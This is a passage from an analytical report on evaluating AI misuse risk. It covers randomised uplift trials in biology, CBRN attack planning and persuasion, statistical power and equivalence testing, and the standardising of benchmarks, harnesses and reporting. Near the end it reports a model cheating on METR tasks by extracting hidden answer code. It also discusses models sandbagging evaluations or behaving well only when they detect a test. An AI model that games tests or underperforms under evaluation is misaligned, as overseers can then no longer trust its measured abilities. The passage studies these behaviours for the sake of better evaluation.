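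The study's method of assigning people probably doesn't explain it either, although that method was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without the models, in a fixed order. The study randomly assigned the other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, to one condition each. Alternating allows each person's results to be compared with their own, but when the order is predictable, practice or differences between tasks can distort the result. Such distortions seem unlikely to produce gaps as wide as the one on the Virology Capabilities Test, where novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them.

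The outcome each study measured better explains the difference in their results. In the computer study, novices could submit the model's answer, and often would have scored higher if they had. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model working alone scored 60.5%, while novices using models scored 42.2%. In Active Site's laboratory study, participants had to apply the advice by hand to produce living cells and correct DNA.

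The quality of the advice mattered too. The models gave Active Site's participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for cloning. The model group submitted its first requests for cloning materials sooner, but was no more likely to get the right ones.

One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks supports the idea that the models mainly helped people find information. For a long virology design problem, they gave every participant the key published paper. The models' advantage disappeared on this task, and participants scored 53.4% with the models and 58.2% without them. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

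The two studies also left different amounts of room for improvement. More than half of Active Site's control group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help could have raised the success rate only about 1.8-fold. This limit can't explain the results for cloning or virus production, where most of the control group failed and the models could have made a much bigger difference.

I think the two results are consistent. Language models gave novices much better answers on a screen, but better answers did not greatly increase the number who could do the laboratory work.

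### Trials of attack planning

Trials of written attack plans have found smaller effects than the computer study did, so the difference between screen and laboratory does not explain every result. For a study published in 2024, RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. RAND assigned the teams at random and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were (P = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because its models dated from the summer of 2023 and 15 teams were too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

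Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, ran a larger study of planning in all four CBRN domains. Experts scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had produced it. Some plans made with the model's help were rated equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain. The control group showed how much people could do without the model. A red-teamer who saw only the best plans, without that comparison, might have concluded that the model was dangerous in every domain.

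The study also shows why a suitable control group matters. Gupta and colleagues compared the plans of people who used the model from the start with those of people who had only a search engine. Another group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, but nobody revised for a second day without the model. Any improvement in the revised plans may have come partly from the extra day's work, so the first comparison is better evidence of what the model contributed.

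Gains may be smaller for planning than for benchmark questions because a benchmark question needs only one right answer, while experts judge whether a whole plan would work, and one serious mistake can ruin it.

### Persuasion

Trials have found larger and more consistent effects when the model talks directly to the person it is meant to influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that compare how well AI and people change minds. The third used 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than they did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5).

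A change in stated attitude may not lead to action, so the researchers ran a fourth randomised experiment in which AI and canvassers from the same firm tried to persuade people to give money to charity. To learn how AI elicited donations, they asked the people being persuaded to rate their conversation partner on 14 items covering mechanisms such as emotional appeal and information about what a gift achieves. Both experiments used text conversations, which may have removed any advantage the canvassers have in person. AI also had a willing listener in both, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first.

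*How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes earlier experiments on which features of a model make it persuasive. They tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues and involved nearly 77,000 British participants, according to the University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers worked on them. Model size was not the main driver of persuasion, and very small models could match the largest ones after being trained to persuade. A regulator that used model size or training compute to choose which models to test for persuasion could therefore miss some of the most persuasive.

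These trials involve fewer steps than Active Site's. The participant reads an argument written by the model, and researchers can measure the outcome straight away. Participants don't have to learn a manual skill first, and every one of them provides a usable measurement, whereas only nine people in the whole Active Site trial completed the core tasks.

### What benchmarks could not have shown

The most useful result of the Active Site trial may be the performance of the control group. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with cell culture because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices in the control group, who had only the internet, managed it. According to METR, novices' baseline ability had been a major point of disagreement before the trial. A benchmark that tests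 only the model cannot settle that disagreement.

The trial also showed that users' impressions can be unreliable. Between weeks two and eight, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A survey of the control group alone would have overstated how useful the models' users found them.

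Random assignment added little to other findings, which came from watching novices work. The researchers could have found the models' incorrect DNA sequences in the chat logs without a control group. Zhang and colleagues also didn't need one to find that 89.6% of participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it does not show how many of their questions a safeguard should have blocked.

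Some comparisons within a randomised trial are not themselves randomised. In Active Site's trial, the heaviest users of language models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture than the lightest users. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. But participants decided how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for the most help. To find out whether heavier use helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use or training.

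The Active Site trial used only models from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat would find. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

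## When can a randomised trial not settle a safety question?

The Active Site trial found no significant difference in how many novices finished its core tasks. How strongly this result supports a claim that language models are safe depends on how small an effect the trial could have detected. Even a trial large enough to detect any effect worth worrying about would cover only certain people, models and tasks.

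### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

In the control group, 6.6% of people finished. Suppose a new trial has the same control rate, p₀, and 77 people in each group, n, and that a proportion p₁ of the people with a model finish. By the normal approximation, the gap between the two observed rates has a standard error (its typical variation from one such trial to the next) of

SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

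A one-sided test at the 5% level treats the gap as significant if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The power of the test is therefore

power = Φ((p₁ − p₀)/SE − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If the model doubles the success rate to 13.2%, the true gap is 6.6 percentage points and the standard error is 4.8 points. The power is then Φ(1.38 − 1.645), or about 40%. On average, about ten people would succeed with the model and five without it, but that gap would often vary by three or four people by chance.

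METR's account of the trial gives a 15-percentage-point rise as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. A trial of this size would detect such a rise about 86% of the time.

| True effect of the model | Success rate with the model | Power with 77 people per group | People per group needed for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles success | 13.2% | 40% | About 440 |
| Adds 15 percentage points | 21.6% | 86% | About 110 |
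| Multiplies success by five | 33.0% | Over 99% | About 45 |

A null result from a trial with 40% power is weak evidence that a model has no effect. Suppose someone thinks the model is equally likely to double the success rate or to leave it unchanged. A null result would occur 60% of the time if the model doubles the rate and 95% of the time if it has no effect. By Bayes' rule, a null result should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%. With 95% power, it would lower the estimate to 5%.

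Hong and colleagues at Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group would succeed, slightly more than a doubling. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power. With a control rate of 6.6%, the same relative improvement would have given it only about 46% power. Pilot tests and expert advice had made the tasks look easier than they were, and nobody could know the true control rate until the trial was over.

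### Showing that an effect is small

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model makes little difference. Researchers first choose the largest effect they would accept as harmless, called the margin. They then test the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large, and they may claim equivalence only if they can reject it. The usual version, two one-sided tests, sets a lower limit as well. With a 5% test on each side, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits between the limits. For misuse, only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes attackers less competent isn't a safety problem.

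The answer a trial gives can depend on the size of increase it is required to rule out. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates has an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial ruled out a tripling but not a doubling. A standard interval for the difference between the rates, calculated from the same counts, has an upper limit of about 7 percentage points, so the trial also ruled out a 15-point rise. A developer could correctly cite the 15-point result, and a critic could correctly reply that a doubling was still possible.

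Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one that the data happen to satisfy. Hong and colleagues designed their study as a superiority trial, which tests whether the models help, so adding a margin now would not make it a proper equivalence test. A new trial to rule out a doubling from 6.6% would need about 310 people per group to have a 95% chance of succeeding if the model had no effect.

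### Which error should researchers guard against?

Researchers disagree about which error a trial should guard against most. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims to limit false positives, while Vaccaro and colleagues keep the customary 0.05 but ask for 95% power to reduce the chance of missing a real effect.

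Invented but plausible numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model doubles novices' success and a 90% chance that it does nothing. The developer adds safeguards if a trial finds an effect and releases the model without them if it doesn't. Count the cost of needless safeguards as 1. The expected cost of relying on the trial is then

0.1 × (chance of a miss) × (cost of a miss) + 0.9 × (chance of a false alarm)

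| Policy | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm | Expected cost if a miss costs 1 | Expected cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 per group, threshold 0.005 | 88% | 0.5% | 0.09 | 8.8 |
| 77 per group, threshold 0.05 | 60% | 5% | 0.11 | 6.1 |
| 77 per group, threshold 0.20 | 30% | 20% | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| 440 per group, threshold 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Always add safeguards, with no trial | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.9 |

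With 77 people per group, the strict threshold is the best of the three if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, and the worst if a miss is a hundred times as harmful. In the second case, a developer who drops its safeguards after a null result from the small trial does worse than one who never runs a trial and keeps them. The larger trial is worth running in both cases. For a catastrophic risk, the choice of threshold therefore matters less than running a large enough trial, or keeping the safeguards when the only evidence for relaxing them is a small one.

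*Principles and Guidelines* is less rigid than its threshold suggests. It asks researchers to treat P values as a continuum, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", and allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. It also suggests equivalence tests for researchers who expect little or no effect. A P value of 0.03 would therefore still be reported as suggestive. This is a good rule for deciding what to claim in a journal, but it gives no guidance on what a developer should do about a suggestive result the week before a release. That decision has to take into account the consequences of the two errors.

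Vaccaro and colleagues' position depends on which effect they consider too small to matter. With a control rate of 6.6%, a trial with 45 people per group could meet their standard for their example, a fivefold increase, but would quite often miss a doubling. Whether a trial can detect a fivefold increase also depends on the control rate. If 0.1% of people succeed unaided, detecting one takes about 4,000 people per group, and if more than 20% do, a fivefold increase is impossible. The smallest effect of concern has to come from an analysis of the threat, including how many people might attempt the act and how much harm one success would do.

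The two positions also differ on what to do when a study tests many outcomes. The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of chance findings by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 20 tests at an overall level of 5% would each need a P value below 0.0025. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such a strict correction can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report corrected and uncorrected P values side by side.

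In the Amazon study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction and set two further requirements for material uplift. The improvement had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, and it had to appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Requiring both comparisons protects against false alarms, but if each had 80% power and the two were independent, the chance of passing both would be only 64%. The rule would also exclude a model that greatly helped people start a plan but did nothing for those revising one, even though an attacker needs only one kind of help. The study found that the two kinds of help can differ, with statistically significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain.

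### Describing instead of testing

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US would rather give up significance testing for these studies altogether. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), they gave ten laboratory employees with no bench experience three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five the internet alone.

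Three people with the model and one without it completed the task at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it, though laboratory analysis confirmed the product for only three and two of them respectively. With groups this small, a one-sided exact test can reach the 5% level only if the totals differ by at least four. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, so they advise against treating the completion rates as a true measure of the task's difficulty.

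Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They prefer a detailed record of where people fail, what they ask the model and how they respond to its mistakes. Their observations support part of this argument. During early work with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The researchers concluded that restricting instructions for specific equipment might hinder misuse, a safeguard that a comparison of success rates would not have suggested.

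Their case against testing is weaker. They write that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer, but several developers tie decisions about release and safeguards to thresholds, and Gupta and colleagues used their results to decide which safeguards Amazon's model needed before wider release. Variation between people is also a reason to use larger samples and random assignment, which exist to deal with it.

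Their rule of thumb for sample size also conflates the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure with the chance that an attacker succeeds. They suggest that the group with the model should be about as large as the inverse of the chance of giving up. If that chance is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people, which they justify as a way to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. Even if 1% were the success rate, 100 people would produce at least one success only about 63% of the time.

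Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, because a task that most people manage unaided leaves little room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows the drawback, since its core tasks were so hard that only nine people finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues also favour a sensible compromise, which is to divide the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that each segment provides data on everyone.

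The Active Site tasks were only partly separable, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. The model group's lead in virus production may therefore have come partly from having more people who qualified to attempt it. Among those who qualified, 26% of the model group and 21% of the control group succeeded, a much smaller relative gap than the one between the full groups. Even this comparison is not a randomised one, because qualifying depended on success at cell culture.

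### What can change while a trial runs

Recruiting more participants would give a trial enough statistical power, but it would not establish what the result applies to. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about this in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. They did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may not reflect what developers have learned from their own trials.

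A language model can change during a study, which Paskov and colleagues rate as the problem most specific to these models. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity experiment noticed before the study started that the model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. If a change reaches every participant using the model at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result applies to a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same group no longer receive the same treatment.

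Participants in Active Site's trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. They could also switch freely between three companies' models. This mimics real use well, but it means the trial measured the combined effect of all the models. A developer deciding on a release needs to know what its own model adds to those already available, and this trial could not show that for any of the three companies.

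Developers could keep a fixed version of an AI system available to researchers for the length of a study, as some of the interviewees proposed. The treatment would then stay the same throughout the trial, but most users may have stopped using that version by the time the results are published.

The control group can also change, if its members use the model on their own. One practitioner pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot at home. Suppose a model really adds 15 percentage points to a control rate of 6.6%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and benefits just as much. The control rate rises to 9.6%, the measured gap shrinks to 12 points, and the power of a trial with 77 people per group falls from 86% to about 67%. This error is a particular problem in a safety trial because it makes the model look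 less dangerous than it is.

Researchers can reduce cheating with locked-down computers, separate rooms, and a period after the study when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Large rewards for success make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group a stronger reason to cheat.

Even if everyone in the control group follows the rules, researchers must decide what the group may use. As AI becomes part of search engines and office software, fewer people use the internet without it. Researchers could instead give the control group last year's models, which would show what the new model adds. But if each of three generations raises success by 30% over the one before, every trial will show a modest effect while the total rises about 2.2-fold. One practitioner compared this gradual increase to a boiling frog. Comparing each new model with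 a control group that has no AI would capture the full increase, but would give researchers little information about the effect of releasing one more model.

### Participants and pathways

Researchers who study misuse have to recruit stand-ins for attackers. Cost limits who researchers can recruit even when the people they want are law-abiding. One practitioner, for example, used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. In the Active Site trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates. They probably had less at stake than a determined attacker, and less time, since they had only eight weeks.

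A trial also estimates an average effect, while a catastrophe may depend on a few unusual people. If a model enables one person in a hundred to do something they otherwise could not, there is about a 46% chance that a group of 77 includes no such person. Researchers can test whether the effect is larger for some people than for others, but *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that such a test takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect.

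Skill with AI is a particular concern because people are still learning to use it. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot experiments. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who gained little from AI today might succeed after six months of learning how to use it. A developer that cannot withdraw a model after release needs to know what people will achieve with it in two years, but a randomised trial can only measure what they achieve with it now.

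The choice of tasks further limits how far the result applies. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. These choices could bias an estimate of the danger in either direction, since the models might have helped with the missing steps, or those steps might have stopped people from finishing. Researchers choose a pathway that is safe and practical to test, whereas an attacker would choose the one on which the model helps most. METR adds that the trial tested novices on established methods. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are scarce and success at original research is hard to define.

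### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's trials of software developers show how a study can lose its control condition as a technology spreads. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on mature projects with which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, so each developer worked under both conditions.

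Developers in a randomised trial expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A survey would have got even the direction of the effect wrong, which is a strong argument for running such trials. But the result was narrow, because it came from 16 people who knew their projects well and used tools from early 2025.

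METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In a notice about redesigning the experiment, METR (2026) explains that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR considers the resulting data unreliable and thinks the results probably understate how much AI speeds people up.

Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half 10%, for an average of 25%. If three quarters of the first group decline to join a trial, the average among the remaining developers is 16%. Random assignment still gives a correct answer for the people who enrolled, but they no longer resemble the developers the researchers wanted to study.

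METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, according to a passage quoted in a personal blog post, Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026). METR bases this belief partly on conversations with participants, but the earlier trial showed how misleading developers' own impressions can be.

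Safety trials could have the same problem. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and its participants had to accept that they might have no chatbot during sessions for eight weeks. If the most enthusiastic AI users increasingly refuse such conditions, trials will lose the people best able to get dangerous help from a model, and the results will understate the risk.

One of the practitioners suggested using staggered product launches instead. If a company gives some regions access before others for technical reasons, the people still waiting form a comparison group, and the study doesn't withhold access from anyone. This could work well for measuring effects on productivity or learning, but it is a poor way to study weapons risks, because the model is already in public use and the outcome is hopefully too rare to count.

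### Cost and speed

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. That is about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 440 people in each group would cost nearly $11 million, although this estimate is probably too high because part of the money went on designing and setting up the study.

METR's author, who helped run the trial, thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. He or she estimates that two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. Comparing those figures with the cost of a trial is fair for a first use, but running a benchmark on another model then costs little, while repeating a trial requires new participants. METR argues that most benchmarks become too easy for models within months, which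 reduces this advantage.

A randomised trial may take too long to finish before a model is released. Companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release, and four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR therefore suggests running trials on a separate schedule, about twice a year, instead of before every release.

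Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps with forecasts. They would use past trials to estimate how well benchmark scores predict uplift, apply the resulting equation to each new model's scores, and run new trials as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a danger threshold. Because the equation has one coefficient for each benchmark, an equation with five benchmarks could fit five trials perfectly even if benchmark scores had no real connection to uplift. Researchers would need many more trials before they could trust it, and far too few comparable laboratory trials exist so far.

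### When the risk is the model's own conduct

In all these trials, the danger comes from a person who uses the model. A model might also cause harm through its own behaviour, for instance by deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions during a long task. *Principles and Guidelines* covers only trials that assign human participants to different kinds of access to AI and measure the effects on those people. That design isn't suited to testing what the model itself will do.

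Researchers can still randomise the conditions under which the model runs. They might give it the same task thousands of times and randomly vary whether each run mentions a human supervisor, offers access to a particular tool or includes a conflict between two instructions. The difference in misconduct rates between runs with and without a feature then shows that feature's effect. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate with 95% power takes about 3,200 runs per condition, which is often feasible with a computer program but not in a laboratory trial with people.

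Researchers can also run an ordinary randomised trial on the people who supervise the model. They could show one group of reviewers warnings from an automated monitor, withhold the warnings from another group, and compare how many planted acts of misconduct each group catches.

Researchers cannot randomly assign a model to real use within an experiment, because every run in the experiment is a test. They can tell the model that a run is real, but a capable model may recognise that it is not. Random assignment balances differences between groups, so it cannot correct for something that all the groups share. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, misconduct will be low in every condition. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability in an evaluation. In a human uplift study, sandbagging would make the model look less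 helpful to attackers than it is, and comparison with the control arm would not reveal the problem.

The number of models is another limit. Thousands of runs can measure one model's behaviour precisely, but they are evidence about that model alone. To find out whether a training method tends to produce deceptive models, researchers would have to train many models and randomly assign a method to each. They can do this with small models, but the results may not carry over to frontier models, and training dozens of frontier models for an experiment would be far too expensive.

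Researchers also have to think of the test conditions before they can assign them. If a model misbehaves only in a situation they did not think of, a randomised trial will miss it.

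## What does standardising a test improve?

Standardising a test makes its results easier to compare and check. It does not ensure that the test measures the right thing, and a whole industry can follow the same procedure and make the same mistake. Developers can standardise the tasks, the procedure for running and scoring them, the way they report results, and the threshold at which a result triggers a decision. Researchers have measured how far results vary when procedures differ, and how much developers' reports leave out. The claim that standards lead to better safety decisions is still supported mainly by argument.

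### The same tasks

If two developers test their models on different questions, nobody can tell whether a gap in scores comes from the models or the questions. Using the same tasks solves this problem, but only if developers also use the same answer format and other test details. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

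The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between the two models, although the question sets also differed slightly. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, because it came out after the o3 report.

Developers may also train on public questions, so some test makers keep theirs private. DualChem, for example, is a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI and a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about two thirds. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on hidden datasets with common metrics, though its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public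 safety.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get from a model. The published scores compare 30 models fairly, but like other benchmark scores, they don't measure how much a model helps a novice.

The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, standardises the tasks, the scoring and the grades. The first version, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons keeps about half of the roughly 24,000 prompts private. Automated evaluators check whether each answer breaks a written standard, and the tested system receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

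The middle grades depend on how a system compares with reference models, so they show whether it is worse than its peers but not whether it is safe. The top grade allows bad answers to 0.1% of prompts, or 12 in 12,000. That limit is much stricter than China's pass rate, but both suit common harms better than help with weapons.

### The same procedure

The testing procedure can determine the result even when the tasks are identical. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The games measure general ability, not danger, but safety testers also have to choose a harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

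In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

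| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 percentage points. Effort seemed to matter only in the Standard harness, where scores varied by 45 points across effort levels, compared with three points in the other harness.

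ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. It now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. Journalists had already mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Standard harness. Astra's best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%. In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score.

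For a safety decision, the higher score usually matters more, because people who misuse a model can use the provider's features too. A regulator who required the Standard harness for every model would rank the models fairly but badly underestimate what Astra can do.

METR (2026) had a similar scoring problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

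| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows why none of these rules is simply correct. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four, including two that it could have solved honestly. It could therefore have solved 60% of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives a score of 40%, counting it as success gives 80%, and leaving out the tasks where it cheated gives four out of six, or 67%.

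A fixed rule stops evaluators from picking whichever number they prefer, but the size of the error still depends on how often the model cheats, so two equally able models will get different scores if one cheats more. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a complete standard would have to cover that too. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. With so few long tasks, a few disputed results can change the estimate a lot.

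METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, so its judgement of the danger did not depend on choosing among them.

### Guidance on running benchmarks

The AI Act requires "standardised protocols" without saying which. NIST's draft AI 800-2 is the best-known guidance on what such a protocol might contain for benchmarks. This voluntary guidance covers how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

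Government bodies from nine countries and the EU built on the draft in July. They work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), separates how evaluators score a model's answers from how they get the model to produce them. Evaluators should always score in a comparable way. How far they should fix the prompts and settings depends on their aim, because a prompt that suits one model may prevent another from showing what it can do.

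METR's treatment of cheating is a scoring rule, so evaluators should apply the same rule to every model. ARC Prize's choice of harness affects how a model produces its answers, so the right harness depends on whether the aim is to compare models or to find out the most a single model can do.

The network also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. This may produce prompts that work only on those questions, which inflates the score. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final test.

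This makes the score less biased but also less precise. On a benchmark of 500 questions, evaluators would have 100 to 150 left for the final test. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error would be four to five percentage points, compared with just over two for the full set. The guide treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and the loss of precision is less of a problem for large benchmarks.

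Better statistics can recover some of that precision. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST applied a family of statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This measured benefit comes from better analysis, which a single evaluator could adopt without a common standard.

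The network has also run joint testing exercises, in which institutes in different countries test the same models. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. In a later exercise, participants tested two models' safeguards in ten languages and found that people still had to check the automated scoring. These exercises are direct evidence that evaluators need to agree on details, but they were not designed to test whether such agreement makes evaluators' judgements about danger more accurate.

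The network's guide and NIST's draft cover only automated tests. The guide explicitly leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. In November 2026 the NIST centre asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for superintelligence). NIST doesn't seem to be working towards one official test for everything. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further draft, AI 200-2, that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

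### The same reporting

Common reporting rules address a different problem: outsiders often cannot tell how a developer ran its test. For benchmarks of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist that they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers would report:

- the threat the test concerns, the results that would raise or rule out concern, and an example question
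- the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and how testers tried to bring out its full ability
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how human experts performed, or another point of comparison
- the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

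Developers can withhold sensitive details from the public if they show them to an independent body and publish a statement from it.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test. For example, the criteria for automated grading don't apply to a test with human graders. Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part, but no report met any of the other seven.

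Individual tests did worse. For any single test, the Opus 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report at most five of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, fully explained how testers drew out the model's ability, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Applying the criteria requires judgement. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately. All three then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object. The sample was small, and it probably makes reporting look better than it was, because the researchers chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

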